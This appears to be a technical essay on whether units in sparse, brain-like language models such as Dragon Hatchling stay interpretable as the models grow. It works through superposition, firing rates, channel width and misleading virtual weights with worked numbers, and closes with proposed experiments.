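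Their main evidence of readable parts comes from a version trained on translations of debates in the European Parliament. They looked for synapses whose strength distinguished sentences about a given concept from other sentences. One synapse strengthened at the names of currencies, including both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", and another at the names of countries. They tested the currency synapse on 50 new sentences about currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. When each currency sentence was paired with each politics sentence, the currency sentence produced the higher synapse value in 95 per cent of pairs.

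Chance is a poor explanation for this result, even though a group of 8,192 neurons has 67 million possible synapses to search. The best of 67 million random synapses would score this high less than once in a million tries. The small test set is a more serious problem. If the synapse also strengthened for an unrelated topic that appears in one sentence in a hundred, there would be a 60 per cent chance that none of the 50 political sentences mentioned it. A search for the best synapse also can't show how many of the others have one meaning.

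A synapse can be readable even when the neurons it connects are polysemantic. Suppose one neuron responds to currencies and weather, and another to currencies and sport. The synapse between them strengthens mainly for currencies, the one topic that activates both. If two neurons are each active on 5 per cent of tokens, independently of each other, they are both active on only one token in 400, so a synapse can be much more selective than either neuron.

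The trained model also stores its synapses mixed together. For 8,192 neurons, it would keep a table of 8,192 × 256 numbers, 32 times smaller than a full table of synapses. Kosowski and colleagues calculated the synapse strengths from the record of neural activity, so the currency synapse is a good description of what the neurons did together. It does not have a separate entry in the model's memory.

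Kosowski and colleagues also joined two models, one trained further on French and the other on Portuguese, into a single model twice the size. Without more training, the joined model translated into English nearly as well as the two original models, but when translating from English it mixed Spanish, French and Portuguese in the same sentence. Labels that are correct for neurons in a small model may therefore be less reliable once those neurons are combined with others.

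Byrnes's doubts about interpreting a brain-like model apply no matter how sparse the model is. Dragon Hatchling partly avoids one of them, the problem of continual learning, because processing text changes its synapses but not the trained weights that determine what its neurons respond to. If a model also moved its memories into those weights, its neurons would need new labels.

### More features than units

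Suppose a small brain-like model has one feature per unit. Whether a larger version would too depends first on how many features it represents. Nobody knows that number, so the table covers several possibilities. It starts with 10,000 units and 10,000 features, and increases the units to a million.

| Features grow in proportion to | Features in the larger model | Features per unit |
|---|---|---|
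| the square root of the number of units | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| the number of units | 1 million | 1 |
| the number of units to the power 1.2 | 2.5 million | 2.5 |
| the number of units to the power 1.5 | 10 million | 10 |

If the exponent is above 1, units in a large enough model have to share features again, or the model has to leave features out. Dead units increase the ratio of features to live units. If 23 per cent died, as in the widest Sparse Transformer, the second row would have 1.3 features per live unit.

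Limiting how many units are active does not prevent features from sharing units. Suppose a network has 8,192 units and every input contains four features, each represented by its own pair of units, so that eight units are active. There are 33.5 million possible pairs. If 100,000 of them, chosen at random, represent features, each unit takes part in about 24 features. The eight active units form 28 pairs, four of which represent the features in the input. Among the other 24 pairs, an average of 0.07 also represent features, so about one input in 14 seems to contain a feature that is not there. A network that could tolerate this error rate could represent 12 times as many features as it has units while keeping 99.9 per cent of the units silent.

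### Features rarer than the firing rate

Even when there are plenty of units, a unit can also respond to several features if training makes it fire more often than any one feature occurs. Whether this happens depends on the unit's firing rate divided by the feature's frequency. In the next table, each feature appears in one input in 100,000, and no two features appear together.

| Active units | Average firing rate | Features needed to reach it |
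|---|---|---|
| 5% of any number | 1 in 20 | 5,000 |
| 8 of 8,192 | 1 in 1,024 | 98 |
| 8 of 1 million | 1 in 125,000 | 0.8 |

Making a model larger therefore helps if the number of active units stays fixed, but not if the percentage does. SAILnet belongs in the first row because it sets a target rate for every unit. Dragon Hatchling has a similar average rate but no target, so some of its neurons can fire rarely while others fire often. Firing rates can also vary this way in the Sparse Transformer, because its limit applies to the whole layer.

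The Sparse Transformer does limit how rarely a neuron can be active, though. Korznikov and colleagues reset any neuron that was active on fewer than five tokens in a million, so a feature that occurs less than once in 200,000 tokens could not keep a neuron of its own. A larger model that represents rarer features would need a lower threshold.

The Poisson objective avoids this problem because training can lower a unit's baseline as far as necessary. Suppose a unit fires five spikes on average when its feature is present and none otherwise, and the feature appears with probability p. The best baseline is 5p, and with β = 1 the information term then adds a penalty of 5 ln(1/p) per appearance of the feature. The penalty is 23 if the feature appears in one input in 100 and 46 if it appears in one in 10,000. Giving the same unit a second, equally common feature reduces the penalty by 5 ln 2, or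 about 3.5, per appearance, however rare the features are. Rarity therefore adds no pressure to share a unit, although the growing penalty could lead the network to ignore very rare features.

### Channels narrower than the codes they carry

Even if units stay readable, the signals between areas may be mixed, as in Isely and colleagues' compressed messages. When k of n features are active at a time, Liu and colleagues use k ln(n/k) as the approximate width below which exact recovery is not guaranteed.

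| Units | Active at a time | k ln(n/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 55 |
| 1 million | 8 | 94 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 150,000 |

A channel hardly has to widen as the model grows if the number of active units stays fixed, but it has to widen in proportion to the total number of units if the percentage of active units stays fixed. A single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a much wider channel. According to Shi and colleagues, the width must grow nearly in proportion to the square of the number of active features. With 1,000 active units, that is about a million, so compression would have no benefit.

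Dragon Hatchling is well below these widths. The version with 65,536 neurons passes signals between them through 256 dimensions. When 2.5 per cent of a layer is active, or about 1,640 neurons, k ln(n/k) is about 6,000, so later layers cannot recover exactly which neurons were active, though they may not need to. Kosowski and colleagues note that their model can be scaled up by adding only neurons, but this would widen the gap between the dimensions it has and the number needed for exact recovery.

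A narrow channel also makes connections hard to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They used a transcoder to replace its neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied the model's matrices to find how strongly each token, position and feature directly affects the parts of the model that take input from it. This gives about 331 million *virtual weights*, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

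Some of these weights exist only because the stream is narrow. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only do harm. The example is convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so the weight can't be the result of a poor method for finding features.

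Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight changed the model's predictions and, for a sample, whether it improved them. They found many large weights that were useless and many small ones that were useful. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (units of cross-entropy using natural logarithms), but left about 100 million weights in a one-layer model. They estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. They think a better choice of features might give a sparser description.

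Adding units without widening the channel would produce more such accidents. If the units' directions were random in 256 dimensions, a given unit would have a cosine above 0.2 with about five of 8,192 others, or with more than 600 of a million others. Anyone who found a strong connection from an "apple" unit to a "violin" unit would have to check whether the two were ever active in circumstances where the connection mattered.

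### Why growth rewards superposition

Superposition may partly explain why larger models perform better. Shi and colleagues note that researchers have proposed that it explains neural scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss as its size increases. They cite 2025 work by a different Liu and colleagues, who link superposition to the fall in loss as a model gets wider.

Widening a channel could reduce the interference between features that overlap. If features are stored as random directions in a channel of m dimensions and k of them are active, the others add an average squared error of about (k − 1)/m to the readout of any one feature. With 40 active features, going from 256 to 512 dimensions halves this error, from 0.15 to 0.08. A network that doesn't overlap its features can keep only as many as it has dimensions. Suppose it keeps the most common of a billion features, and the nth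 most common appears 1/n times as often as the most common. The same widening would then reduce the share of feature occurrences it misses only from 71 to 68 per cent.

An enforced limit on active units changes this incentive but does not remove it. The limit discourages a network from spreading one feature over many units, since a feature cannot use 100 units when only eight may be active. Two rare features can still share a unit, because the limit restricts how many units are active, not how many features each one represents. In the channel between layers, sparse activity even makes superposition more useful, because the network can represent more features before interference matters.

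A sparsity limit would therefore tend to move superposition from the units into the channels. The Sparse Transformer fits this pattern. Its neurons are fairly readable, and features share channels in its residual stream.

### Measurements on a larger model

If units in a larger brain-like model each carried several features, researchers could find the cause by changing one part of the design at a time and retraining.

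| Change | Too many features | Firing rate too high | Channel too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| More units, same firing rate per unit | fewer features per unit | little change | messages more mixed |
| Lower firing rate, same number of units | still shared, or some features lost | fewer features per unit | messages easier to unpack |
| Wider channel, same units | little change | little change | fewer misleading connections |

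To estimate fairly what share of units have one meaning, these tests need randomly drawn units and an untrained model of each size as a control. To reliably detect a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, researchers would need to judge about 290 units from each model. Elhage and colleagues judged 60 at each size in 2022.

The number of features in the training text is unknown, but researchers could also add some of their own. They could invent 1,000 people, give each a name and a few facts, and mention some once in 10,000 words, others once in 100,000, and others once in a million. After training, they could insert each name into new sentences and record which units respond. If the rarest names shared units with unrelated people while many units were dead or nearly silent, the cause would probably not be a shortage of units, and researchers should first check the lower bound on firing. If every name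 had its own unit but the model still confused two people's facts, they should look at the channel between the layers. Switching off one person's unit and testing the facts about the other 999 would show whether the model relies on those units.
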